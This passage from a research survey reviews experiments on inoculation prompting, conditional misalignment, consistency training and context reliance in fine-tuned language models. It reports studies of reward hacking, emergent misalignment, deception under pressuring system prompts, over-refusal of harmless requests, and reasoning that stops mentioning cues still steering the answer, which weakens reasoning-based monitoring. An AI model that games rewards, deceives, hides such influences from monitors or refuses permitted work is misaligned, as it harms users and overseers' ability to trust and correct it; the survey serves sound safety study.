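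The post also reports that training on honest solutions with the prompt deleted produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. A reader objected that the comparison is misleading because the standard training prompts kept the instruction to pass the tests. That instruction calls for the behavior in the data, so it probably worked as an inoculation prompt and reduced the amount of hacking that standard training produced.

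Another reader pointed out that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely but doesn't necessarily strengthen the process inside the model that originally produced the text, though the experiment can make the two effects look alike. The update favors the easiest way to produce the same tokens, which may be a different process. The attribution problem therefore remains even when the completion states its reasons.

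### When the wrong words set off the behavior

If training ties a behavior to a prompt, the behavior is still in the model, and other prompts may trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) looked for misbehavior that appears only when a question resembles the training data.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a dataset that researchers had considered safe. In it, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and the assistant provides it. Earlier tests had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this data, apparently because the request explains the bad code. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a request for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure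 code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, which reached only 0.3% after training on the educational data.

The educational prompts varied in wording, so a model can learn a response to the prompt without seeing a fixed sentence in training. It can also do so without inoculation. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

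A model can also learn to respond to a prompt regardless of its meaning. Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers' training examples. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models when there was no system prompt. With that prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered the persona in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered it at substantial rates.

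A model that takes on a strange character after being instructed not to has learned to react to the instruction's words rather than their meaning. The words are then a nuisance variable like the brake light, except that the developer added them to try to explain the behavior. The outcome evidently depends a great deal on the choice of prompt. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back.

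A word with no previous meaning might avoid this. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. Before any assistant training, they gave the model documents describing a special mode, named by the token, in which AI systems may behave unsafely. They later fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with system prompts that placed it in this mode. Without the token at test time, the model gave harmful answers to questions like those in training at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model without the special documents. They then tried ordinary words in the system prompt:

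| System prompt in the test | Misalignment on advice questions | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

None of these prompts contains the token. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four gave misbehavior rates of 0.00 and 0.02, so the words alone do not cause the misbehavior. After the fine-tuning, "quarantine" undid the whole benefit on advice questions. In related models trained by reinforcement learning, a prompt stating that the special mode was off often triggered the misbehavior too.

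### Testing the argument about completions

In an experiment that bears on Mallen's argument, Dubiński and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers. The researchers kept confident wrong answers from both models to the same 6,000 questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each model's answers with that system prompt in place. They discarded any answer containing a word that began with the letter "a", because training a model on its own unfiltered output would hardly change it.

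Under the original system prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions after training on its own answers, and to 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers also showed no misbehavior under similar prompts, such as a request for obvious answers, or under a request for right answers.

Mallen's argument predicts the narrower spread but not the lower rate under the original prompt, since on-policy training is supposed to strengthen that prompt's influence. A simpler explanation for both results is that another model's answers are less probable under the model being trained, so training on them changes it more in every way. In further tests on two other models, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable. On-policy training reduced it substantially in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

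The experiment changed which model wrote the answers, whereas Mallen's argument is about changing the prompt they were written under. Work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues discuss, comes closer to testing this argument. When the same permissive prompt was present during sampling and training, inoculation in reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. When the researchers instead rewrote finished transcripts to include a permissive prompt and used them for SFT, misalignment remained, especially on tests in which the model acted as an agent. This fits Mallen's prediction, but the two cases differed in training method as well as in the source of the prompt. Inoculation is also less dependable in some other reinforcement learning setups. *Steering RL Training* found that it gave modest protection against reward hacking and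 that the protection varied widely between runs.

Reasoning in the training data can help as well as harm. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen, with and without the reasoning that preceded them. Misalignment under the training prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when they removed it and left the reasoning markers empty. They suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" acts as a longer inoculation prompt inside the completion. When Qwen had written the answers without reasoning, misalignment was 18.4%, so most of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1% came from something other than the reasoning text.

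### How much of inoculation is conditionalization

The second row of the table with the two-number model gives a reason for caution about all these results. An irrelevant sentence reduced Spanish from 95% to 37% merely because it was present in training and absent from the test. This is conditionalization, in which a model ties whatever it learns to any fixed pattern in its training prompts. Asking for Spanish caused only the further drop from 37% to 7%, so crediting the request with the whole difference between the first and third rows overstates its effect.

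Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, two of Tan's co-authors, looked for this confusion in seven inoculation setups, mostly with smaller models and one training run per condition. They added irrelevant facts to the training prompts, such as the direction in which Venus spins. In most of the setups, some of these prompts weakened unrelated traits. Fixed inoculation prompts also often weakened the trait the developer wanted to keep, which a selective method should not do.

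They then replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so the model had no single phrase to associate with what it learned. The wanted trait usually recovered at least partly, but in most setups some of the unwanted trait also returned.

Riché and Warncke's version of the Spanish and capital-letters experiment only partly follows this pattern. The fixed request suppressed both traits, and rewording it restored the wanted trait but also increased the unwanted one. Irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait and even made both more common on unrelated chat requests, so conditionalization on any fixed sentence can't fully explain these results. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation, when it works well, is mostly genuine, but they could not say how much each effect contributes to a given result.

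They also point out that a test of inoculation can mislead when the added request describes everything the data teach. The model may already do all of it when asked. If so, training has almost nothing left to change, and the unwanted trait fails to spread because the model has learned very little. The test therefore has to show that the model learned the useful part of the data.

Other experiments also gave mixed results. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions protected much less well than requests for the unwanted behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that mentioning their special mode in the system prompt did not reduce misalignment in a model that had not been trained on the documents about it. But documents that gave the mode a harmless meaning, such as making an assistant relate everything to baking, still lowered misalignment by about 9 points on advice questions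 and 13 on other tests. A learned context can apparently keep some misbehavior from spreading even when it does not explain that misbehavior.

### Labels that did not take hold

A sentence in every training example can also have almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 10,000 invented documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. They put strongly worded notices that the story was untrue before and after each document, but the trained models still treated the story as true. Mayne and colleagues call this effect Negation Neglect. When similar documents and notices are in the prompt instead, models correctly treat the claims as false.

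Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and measured how often the trained model identified the invented material as fictional:

| Documents | No notice | Notice that the text is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% |
| A second long set, about a dentist | 30% | 0% |
| Invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| A mixed set | 7% | 12% |

The notices made no consistent difference. The model can learn the distinction, because Penman raised the four figures to between 76% and 94% with a separately trained module that alters each fine-tuning update. The documents in that case carried no notice.

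The attribution problem explains part of this. A model that has learned "Sheeran won" predicts the next word of these documents as well as one that has learned "documents marked false report that Sheeran won". But that alone doesn't explain why inoculation prompts work when the notices don't, since inoculation prompts can also appear in every example.

The difference may be in how surprising the training examples are given the prompt, though no one has tested this here. "You always speak in Spanish" makes a Spanish answer likely before any training. A notice that a story is false does not make it likely that the story will be about Sheeran, a gold medal and a £4 million training facility, so it does little to reduce how much the model must change to learn these details. A prohibition makes the behavior that follows it less expected, which could explain another result from Mayne and colleagues,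 who found that models trained on examples of misbehavior labeled as forbidden adopted it nearly as often as models trained on unlabeled examples.

Negation Neglect may also limit methods that describe bad behavior in order to confine it. Every document that O'Brien and colleagues wrote shows an AI system misbehaving and restricts the misbehavior to the special mode. The misalignment rate on advice questions was 0.26 with 300 million tokens of these documents and 0.38 with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the examples of misbehavior may have come to outweigh the condition attached to them, but they did not test this.

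Labels do sometimes affect what a model learns from a text. Penman cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) in which models gave more weight to information from sources that seemed reliable. The notices about Sheeran were the same for every document in the set, so a model could not improve its predictions by learning which documents were reliable. Using the labels would improve its predictions if the set mixed true and false documents, each accurately labeled and followed by text that depends on whether the document is true.

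## Teaching a model to ignore a cue on purpose

Consistency training deliberately uses disconnected completions. The developer chooses a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a user's unsupported guess, and trains the model to answer a prompt containing the cue as it would answer the same prompt without it. This should work for the same reason that, in the length example, training on shuffled length instructions makes the model less likely to follow them. It is less clear what else the model learns to ignore.

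### Fine-tuning on the answer to a clean prompt

James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, in 2024 to reduce sycophancy. A team at Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it in four steps:

1. Take a prompt without the cue, called the clean prompt.
2. Sample an answer to it from the current model.
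3. Add the cue to the prompt, which makes the wrapped prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the sampled answer after the wrapped prompt.

Write θ₀ for the model before training and θ for the model during it. The loss for one pair is

L = −log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt), with y sampled from p_θ₀(· | clean prompt)

Irpan and colleagues point out that this is a kind of recontextualization.

Suppose a user asks which planet is heavier, (A) Saturn or (B) Jupiter. The model answers B 90% of the time. When the user adds "I think it's A", the model answers B only 60% of the time. The training answers come from the plain question, so 90% of them are B. With q for the probability of B after the wrapped prompt, the loss is

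−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

which is 0.55 at q = 0.6 and reaches its minimum of 0.33 at q = 0.9. Training therefore brings the model back to where it was before the user offered a guess. It doesn't push the model to 100%, because none of the four steps consults the right answer. If the model had preferred Saturn when asked plainly, the same procedure would have taught it to hold on to Saturn, even against a user who correctly suggested Jupiter.

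### Matching internal activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which needs no sampled answers. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. ACT trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those that the original model had on the clean one:

L = average over layers and tokens of ‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_θ₀(clean prompt)‖²

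The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all tokens made the model's behavior diverge. Before any training, the team tested the idea by copying clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

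Other parts of the network can also be the target. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. AttCT matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and MLPCT matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks.

### The Google DeepMind results

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on questions to which the user had added a wrong answer, then tested on MMLU questions. The first three columns give the share of cases in which the model did not pick the user's wrong suggestion. The last three give accuracy on the same benchmark without suggestions:

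| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, BCT | Resisted, ACT | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

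BCT barely reduced accuracy. The source of the answers had a much larger effect. When the team trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same kind of pairs but with answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it resisted suggestions less often than before training.

The second test concerned jailbreaks, which are additions to a harmful request meant to get an answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. The team kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly and answered when wrapped. They also tested harmless requests that look harmful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

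| Test | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests defended, ClearHarm | 32.2% | 97.1% | 47.8% |
| Harmful requests defended, WildguardTest | 52.8% | 91.6% | 76.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT defended much better than ACT and refused many more harmless requests. The harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts, but a fall of 25 points on WildJailbreak is too large to be noise. Every training example in this experiment paired a wrapped request with a refusal, so the model could have learned either to ignore the wrapping and judge the request inside it, or to refuse any request wrapped that way. WildJailbreak's harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in style, so the fall suggests that the model partly learned to refuse because of the wrapping. Irpan and colleagues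 expect that adding harmless examples with ordinary answers would correct this, but they tested each method in isolation.

### Cues that still work but go unmentioned

An answer to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, because the prompt doesn't contain one. BCT therefore makes the model less likely both to follow the cue and to mention it. If training reduces mentions of the cue more than it reduces the cue's influence, the model still gives the answer the user suggested, but without mentioning the cue in its reasoning. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this obfuscation in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

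They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on harder questions with six kinds of cue. To measure obfuscation, they looked at responses where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested option and calculated the share that mentioned the cue. BCT lowered this share substantially in both models, both on the cue used in training and on average across the other five. Models fine-tuned in the same way on clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

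Their remedy, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), puts no direct constraint on the reasoning. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. Let p be the share of answers that give the suggested option when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Each answer to the cued prompt then earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer gives the suggested option and 0 if it does not. If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns +0.14. An answer that mentions the user's guess and rejects it earns as much as one that never mentions it.

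RMCT reduced following of the training cue less than BCT did. On the other cues, it did as well as BCT with Llama and better with GPT OSS, where BCT brought no average improvement. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any of those other cues, but it did reduce GPT OSS's mentions of the training cue, so RMCT is only a partial remedy. The reward can't separate mentioning a cue from following it if nearly all the answers that mention the cue also follow it.

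Imran and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this measurement. They sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some switches happened by chance, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that did not influence it. As training weakens a cue's influence, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, which would lower the count of mentions without any obfuscation. But this can't easily explain the Llama results, where both methods weakened the other cues equally but only BCT made the model stop mentioning them.

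RMCT needs far fewer questions (64, against 2,048 for BCT) but 256 sampled answers for each.

### On-policy training against fixed answers

BCT's training answers are off-policy, and they stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared this with a version in which the model being trained, the student, answers the wrapped prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and scores each token of the student's answer. Training reduces the average of

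log p_student(token | wrapped prompt) − log p_teacher(token | clean prompt)

If the student gives the suggested letter a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, their log probabilities differ by 1.6, and training makes the student less likely to choose that letter.

Averaged over three models, the share of answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after training on fixed answers and 8.1% after on-policy training. Both methods defended almost perfectly against a fixed set of jailbreaks. Against attacks optimized for each trained model, on-policy training defended about 99% of the time. The average for training on fixed answers is 87% in the paper's abstract but about 95% in its results section. On-policy training did better by either figure, though the two methods were about equal on one of the three models.

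The difference in ordinary ability was larger. Han and colleagues tested each model on science questions, mathematics and IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. GPT OSS 20B lost between 15 and 35 points on the three tests after sycophancy training on fixed answers, but at most about 7 after on-policy training. After jailbreak training on fixed answers, it scored below 10% on every test, while on-policy training preserved much more of its ability.

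The model's mathematics and science scores fell along with its IFEval score, so the damage was general, and the IFEval drop is weak evidence that the model had learned to disregard instructions. The damage was also far worse than any loss of accuracy that Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw from BCT. The two teams used different models and benchmarks, though, and the DeepMind team chose its learning rates partly by how well they preserved accuracy.

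On-policy training changes how the student reaches its target, but not the target. The best possible student still responds to the wrapped prompt exactly as the teacher responds to the clean one. A teacher that saw no hint is unlikely to write "the user thinks it's C", so this method should also discourage the student from mentioning cues. The sycophancy measures that Han and colleagues define would not reveal this effect, because they count only final answers.

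They also ran the method in reverse, as context distillation. The teacher saw a safety fact, for instance that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for toddlers, and the student did not. On two of three models, on-policy training was better than training on fixed answers at getting the student to mention such hazards unprompted. The two methods tied on the third.

### When the clean answer is already bad

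The whole approach assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined models for which this was doubtful. They fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults, which gave them 108 faulty models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The average changes in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, were these for ACT and BCT:

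| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT did so in 13 of 20, which could be chance. Neither method reliably affected the spurious correlation, which came from restaurant reviews that mention ambiance, as in the inoculation experiments.

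Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and Google DeepMind's to the starting models. Theirs were already sycophantic, so the clean answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in their printed example asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no guess for the model to agree with. Perhaps the clean answers still had the tone of praise and approval that Africa and Mani describe as typical of these models.

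They also found that the starting model mattered. Averaged over methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models and left it unchanged (−0.2) in the versions Meta had already trained as assistants. The risk therefore seems greatest for developers who apply the method early, before other training has made the model's plain answers trustworthy. As a side effect, scores on a 0-to-1 test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113.

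Some of consistency training's effect has little to do with the cue. Training the faulty models on their own unfiltered answers, without consistency training, lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points but barely affected sycophancy. Similarly, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained a small Gemma model on the usual BCT answers but left the cue out of the prompts. This produced two thirds of BCT's improvement on the cue that BCT had trained on. The same test on Llama made cue following worse.

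### How far the indifference spreads

Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama separately with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT, using the same 1,213 questions, each with a suggested answer at the start of the prompt. They measured how often a wrong cue changed an answer the model otherwise got right. For the cue used in training, this rate fell from 49% to 9–26% in Gemma and from 56% to 4–35% in Llama, depending on the method. The average rate for five other kinds of cue fell much less, and with BCT on Llama it did not fall at all. With BCT, both models more often followed one of these other cues, an argument for a wrong option.

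The effect also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. When the cue came first, as in training, all four methods removed at least 72% of cue following. When it came at the end, ACT and AttCT removed less than 10%, and Llama trained with BCT followed the cue about a fifth more often than before training. The exception was RMCT on Llama, which removed 62%. Varying the cue's position during BCT training helped when the cue came at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came first.

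The trained models could still read the cue. In the original models, a few attention heads carry a suggestion through to the answer. After training, resetting those heads to the values they have without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%.

Training a model to ignore one cue can also change how it responds to others. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT trained only on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, and that MLPCT trained on sycophancy improved resistance to jailbreaks. They also applied BCT to models that misbehaved when given their inoculation prompt again, and it reduced misbehavior under that prompt to near zero. Some transfer was harmful. MLPCT stopped a model from adopting harmful personas described in the prompt, but it also made the model behave worse when the personas were harmless.

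*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives the clearest case of unwanted spread. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models stated falsehoods when a system prompt told them to please the user or gave them a role with something to hide. Training on the models' honest answers to neutral prompts, with the pressuring system prompt put back, removed almost all of the deception. It also made the models worse at following harmless system prompt instructions and at keeping secrets when asked to. Their reasoning stopped mentioning the pressure as well. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness.

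The length experiments left open whether the damage to instruction following spreads to other kinds of instruction. Here, training contradicted one kind of system prompt, and the model also got worse at following other kinds. The reasoning in the training answers may have contributed, since long stretches of it ignore the system prompt.

Tang and Khanna reduced the damage with two changes. They added a short passage before the reasoning, in which the model notes the pressure and decides to answer on the merits, and they mixed in the original model's own responses to harmless system prompts. Deception fell from between 50% and 67% to at most 2.5%, and the models used the system prompt as much as the original model did. Neither change was enough alone. The removal was shallow, because ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could bring most of the deception back and the models still represented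 the pressuring context internally.

### When the same words are evidence

Ignoring a guess is right when it says nothing about the truth. Suppose a question has four options, and the model on its own gives A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. The user says "I believe it's B". If such users are right a fraction r of the time and their errors fall evenly on the other options, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of

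0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7(1 − r)/3)

With r = 0.25, the user is guessing blindly and the probability of B stays at 30%. With r = 0.8, it rises to 84%. The user's sentence could be the same in both cases, even if the first user is a student with no idea and the second is an engineer who has just measured the part. A model should also obey a command from its user but disregard the same command when it is hidden in a document it has to summarize.

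In the data that Gupta and colleagues used, 239 of the 1,213 suggestions (20%) were correct. This is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a model was right to learn to ignore the suggestions in those data. However, it could not learn from them when a suggestion deserves more weight. Even when the suggestion was correct, BCT trained the model to give the answer it had given without the suggestion. That answer differed from the correct suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

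They also measured the cost, which the papers that introduced these four methods had not done. They took questions that the model got wrong on its own, and added either a suggestion of the right answer or a suggestion of another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training:

| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
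|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Testing only wrong suggestions would have shown a clear success, much as testing on held-out demonstrations failed to reveal the fault in the brake-light policy.

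The original models also hardly distinguished correct suggestions from incorrect ones, so training did not remove much ability to judge them. It did remove the benefit of following a user who happened to be right. The prompts gave no reason to believe one suggestion over another, so the test measures how models respond to lucky guesses more than how they respond to evidence.

Work on sycophancy in general comes closer to testing how models respond to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compared a model's response to unsupported pressure with its response to feedback that contained real evidence. Several methods of reducing sycophancy improved one response at the expense of the other, and the two relied on overlapping parts of the network. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models more willing to accept a user's false claim were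 also more willing to accept a true one. Prompts written to discourage sycophancy moved both rates in the same direction. The two tendencies are therefore linked before any consistency training.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by changing its training answers. One version shifted the answers toward the suggestion, as Bayes' rule would for a fairly reliable user. Another used the correct answers, so that the training data included examples of agreeing with users who were right. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning may do better. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues in which the suggestion was right half the time and the model was rewarded for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. Those models kept their performance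 when the suggestion was right.

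## Answers that do not need the supplied context

Training data that nobody has rewritten can also teach a model to neglect its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a short biography that says Einstein loved playing the violin, then asks which instrument he played. "The violin" is correct, and the annotator may have taken it from the biography. But a model that learned this fact in pretraining can give the same answer without reading the biography. The model would have to read the biography if it were about an unknown person called Emmy.

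Whether a completion is disconnected from the supplied text therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned. In the Einstein example, the model can get the answer from either the text or its memory, much as a model could identify the task in the robot demonstrations from either the scene or the instruction.

### Reliance that rises and then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked models' context reliance during instruction tuning. Context reliance is how far an answer depends on information in the prompt rather than on "parametric" knowledge, which is stored in the model's parameters. Context reliance rose early in training, as expected, and then fell while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

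Goyal and colleagues measured how much a model relies on its context by writing prompts that contradict well-known facts. In one set, biographies have the wrong names, so that Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa. Another set describes invented world events, such as an earthquake that moves the capital of Afghanistan from Kabul to Herat. In a third, the model has to end a famous saying with the wrong word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". The model relies on the context if it answers Fermi, Herat or "heavy".

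The researchers fine-tuned three base models with about 7 billion parameters on three common instruction datasets and ran these tests every 50 steps. When Llama-2-7B trained on the TULU dataset, its reliance on the passages about world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Averaged over the tests, it rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%.

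The benchmarks that kept improving include SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer appears word for word in the supplied passage. SQuAD's passages are true, so a model can also do well by answering from memory. An average that included SQuAD therefore did not show the decline.

Telling the model to answer "based on the input context only" did not prevent the drop. Reliance on the sayings peaked well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, so the drop was not ordinary overfitting.

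### Which examples cause the fall

One possible cause is that, during fine-tuning, the model memorizes facts that happen to contradict the tests. Goyal and colleagues checked this with a test on capital cities. About 5% of Alpaca, another instruction dataset, mentions countries or their capitals. Removing those examples made little difference, and reliance on the context still rose and fell.

Reliance on the supplied context fell even after training on only the Alpaca examples that include context, about 30% of the dataset. It also fell after training on SQuAD. These results count against another possible explanation for the drop, which is that too few training examples include context and the rest often ask for facts from memory.

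Removing the examples that needed their context least did help. The researchers measured how well the model could predict each answer with the context deleted, then discarded the 25% of examples whose answers it predicted best. After training on the rest, the model's reliance on context barely dropped with Alpaca and did not drop with SQuAD. The smaller dataset can't explain this, because reliance still fell when they trained on only the Alpaca examples that had context. The filter may also have removed other kinds of examples, such as those with formulaic answers, but the result supports the view that redundant context causes the problem.

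Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simplified transformer that has one layer and one attention head. An input such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital" has a context token, a subject and a relation, and the right answer is the context token. Let α_c and α_s be the shares of attention on the context and the subject, and let v(c) and v(s) be how strongly each of them favors the right answer. If the relation gets no attention, training on one example pushes attention toward the context in proportion to

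α_c α_s (v(c) − v(s)) (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the right answer. The push is negative when memory, which works through the subject, favors the answer more strongly than the context does.

Whether v(c) or v(s) is larger can depend on what the model already knows. Suppose v(c) = 4 in two invented examples. In the first, the model knows nothing about the subject and v(s) = 0. In the second, it knows the answer well and v(s) = 6.

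| Stage and example | Attention on context | p | Push toward context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, context needed | 50% | 30% | +0.70 |
| Start, memory is enough | 50% | 90% | −0.05 |
| After one large step, context needed | 99.9% | 76% | +0.001 |
| After one large step, memory is enough | 96% | 77% | −0.017 |

At the start, attending to the context would reduce the loss much more on the example that needs it, so that example determines the direction of the update. After the step, nearly all of its attention is already on the context, and its gradient contributes little more. On the other example, attention has moved away from the better source, so the model is less certain of an answer it previously predicted well, and the gradient from this example now moves attention back.

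The paper proves that this reversal happens in the simplified model for a suitable learning rate. The proof relies on a first step large enough to overshoot, so it shows only that the reversal is possible, not that it happens in Llama. The paper also finds that questions without any context make the problem worse by adding to the pull toward the subject. Training can make it worse too, by storing the answers to examples that did need their context, so that they no longer need it. Average attention to the context did rise and then fall when Llama-2-7B was trained on Alpaca, though the paper makes no causal claim about this.

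If redundant context is the cause, adding passages that contradict the model's memory should help, since memory then gives the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues added question-and-answer pairs with such passages to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size. Reliance on the context improved on the biographies, which resemble the added pairs, but not on the sayings. So the model learned to rely on passages in one kind of task, but not to follow an instruction that conflicts with a familiar phrase. SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

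### Errors that appear with the chat template

These tests force the model to choose between the prompt and its memory. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* describes a simpler test, in which the model only has to find information in the prompt. The researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, irrelevant text and asked a question that the sentence answers. They measured recall, the share of the sentence's key words that appear in the reply, and averaged it over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

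The researchers compared the pretrained and official instruction-tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. A tuned model normally receives its prompt in a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. With the template, six of the eight tuned models had lower recall than their pretrained versions, by 0.4 to 15.3 points. Without it, recall improved in all eight, and three surpassed their pretrained versions. Llama-2-13B, for example, fell from 98.9% to 91.5% after tuning, but reached 96.1% without the template. The model with the largest loss fell from 100% to 84.7% and recovered to 99.3%.

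The models have the same parameters with and without the template, so tuning can't have destroyed their ability to find the sentence. It seems to have taught them a bias that the template triggers. This resembles the conditionalization in the inoculation experiments, with the template as the fixed pattern in every training prompt.

Other work suggests that the ability survives. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a subspace, a small set of directions in a model's internal activity, that controls whether the model answers from the context or from prior knowledge. They identified it in a fine-tuned model, but it also controlled this behavior in the base and instruction-tuned models of the same family.

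In every model in the retrieval test, adding the template lowered the share of attention on the user's text and raised the share on the assistant's side. These shares were measured at the point where the model is about to write its answer, in the middle-layer attention head that draws most on the user's text, and they exclude the template's own markers. Attention to the user's text fell even in models that still retrieved the sentence perfectly, so less attention does not always lead to errors.

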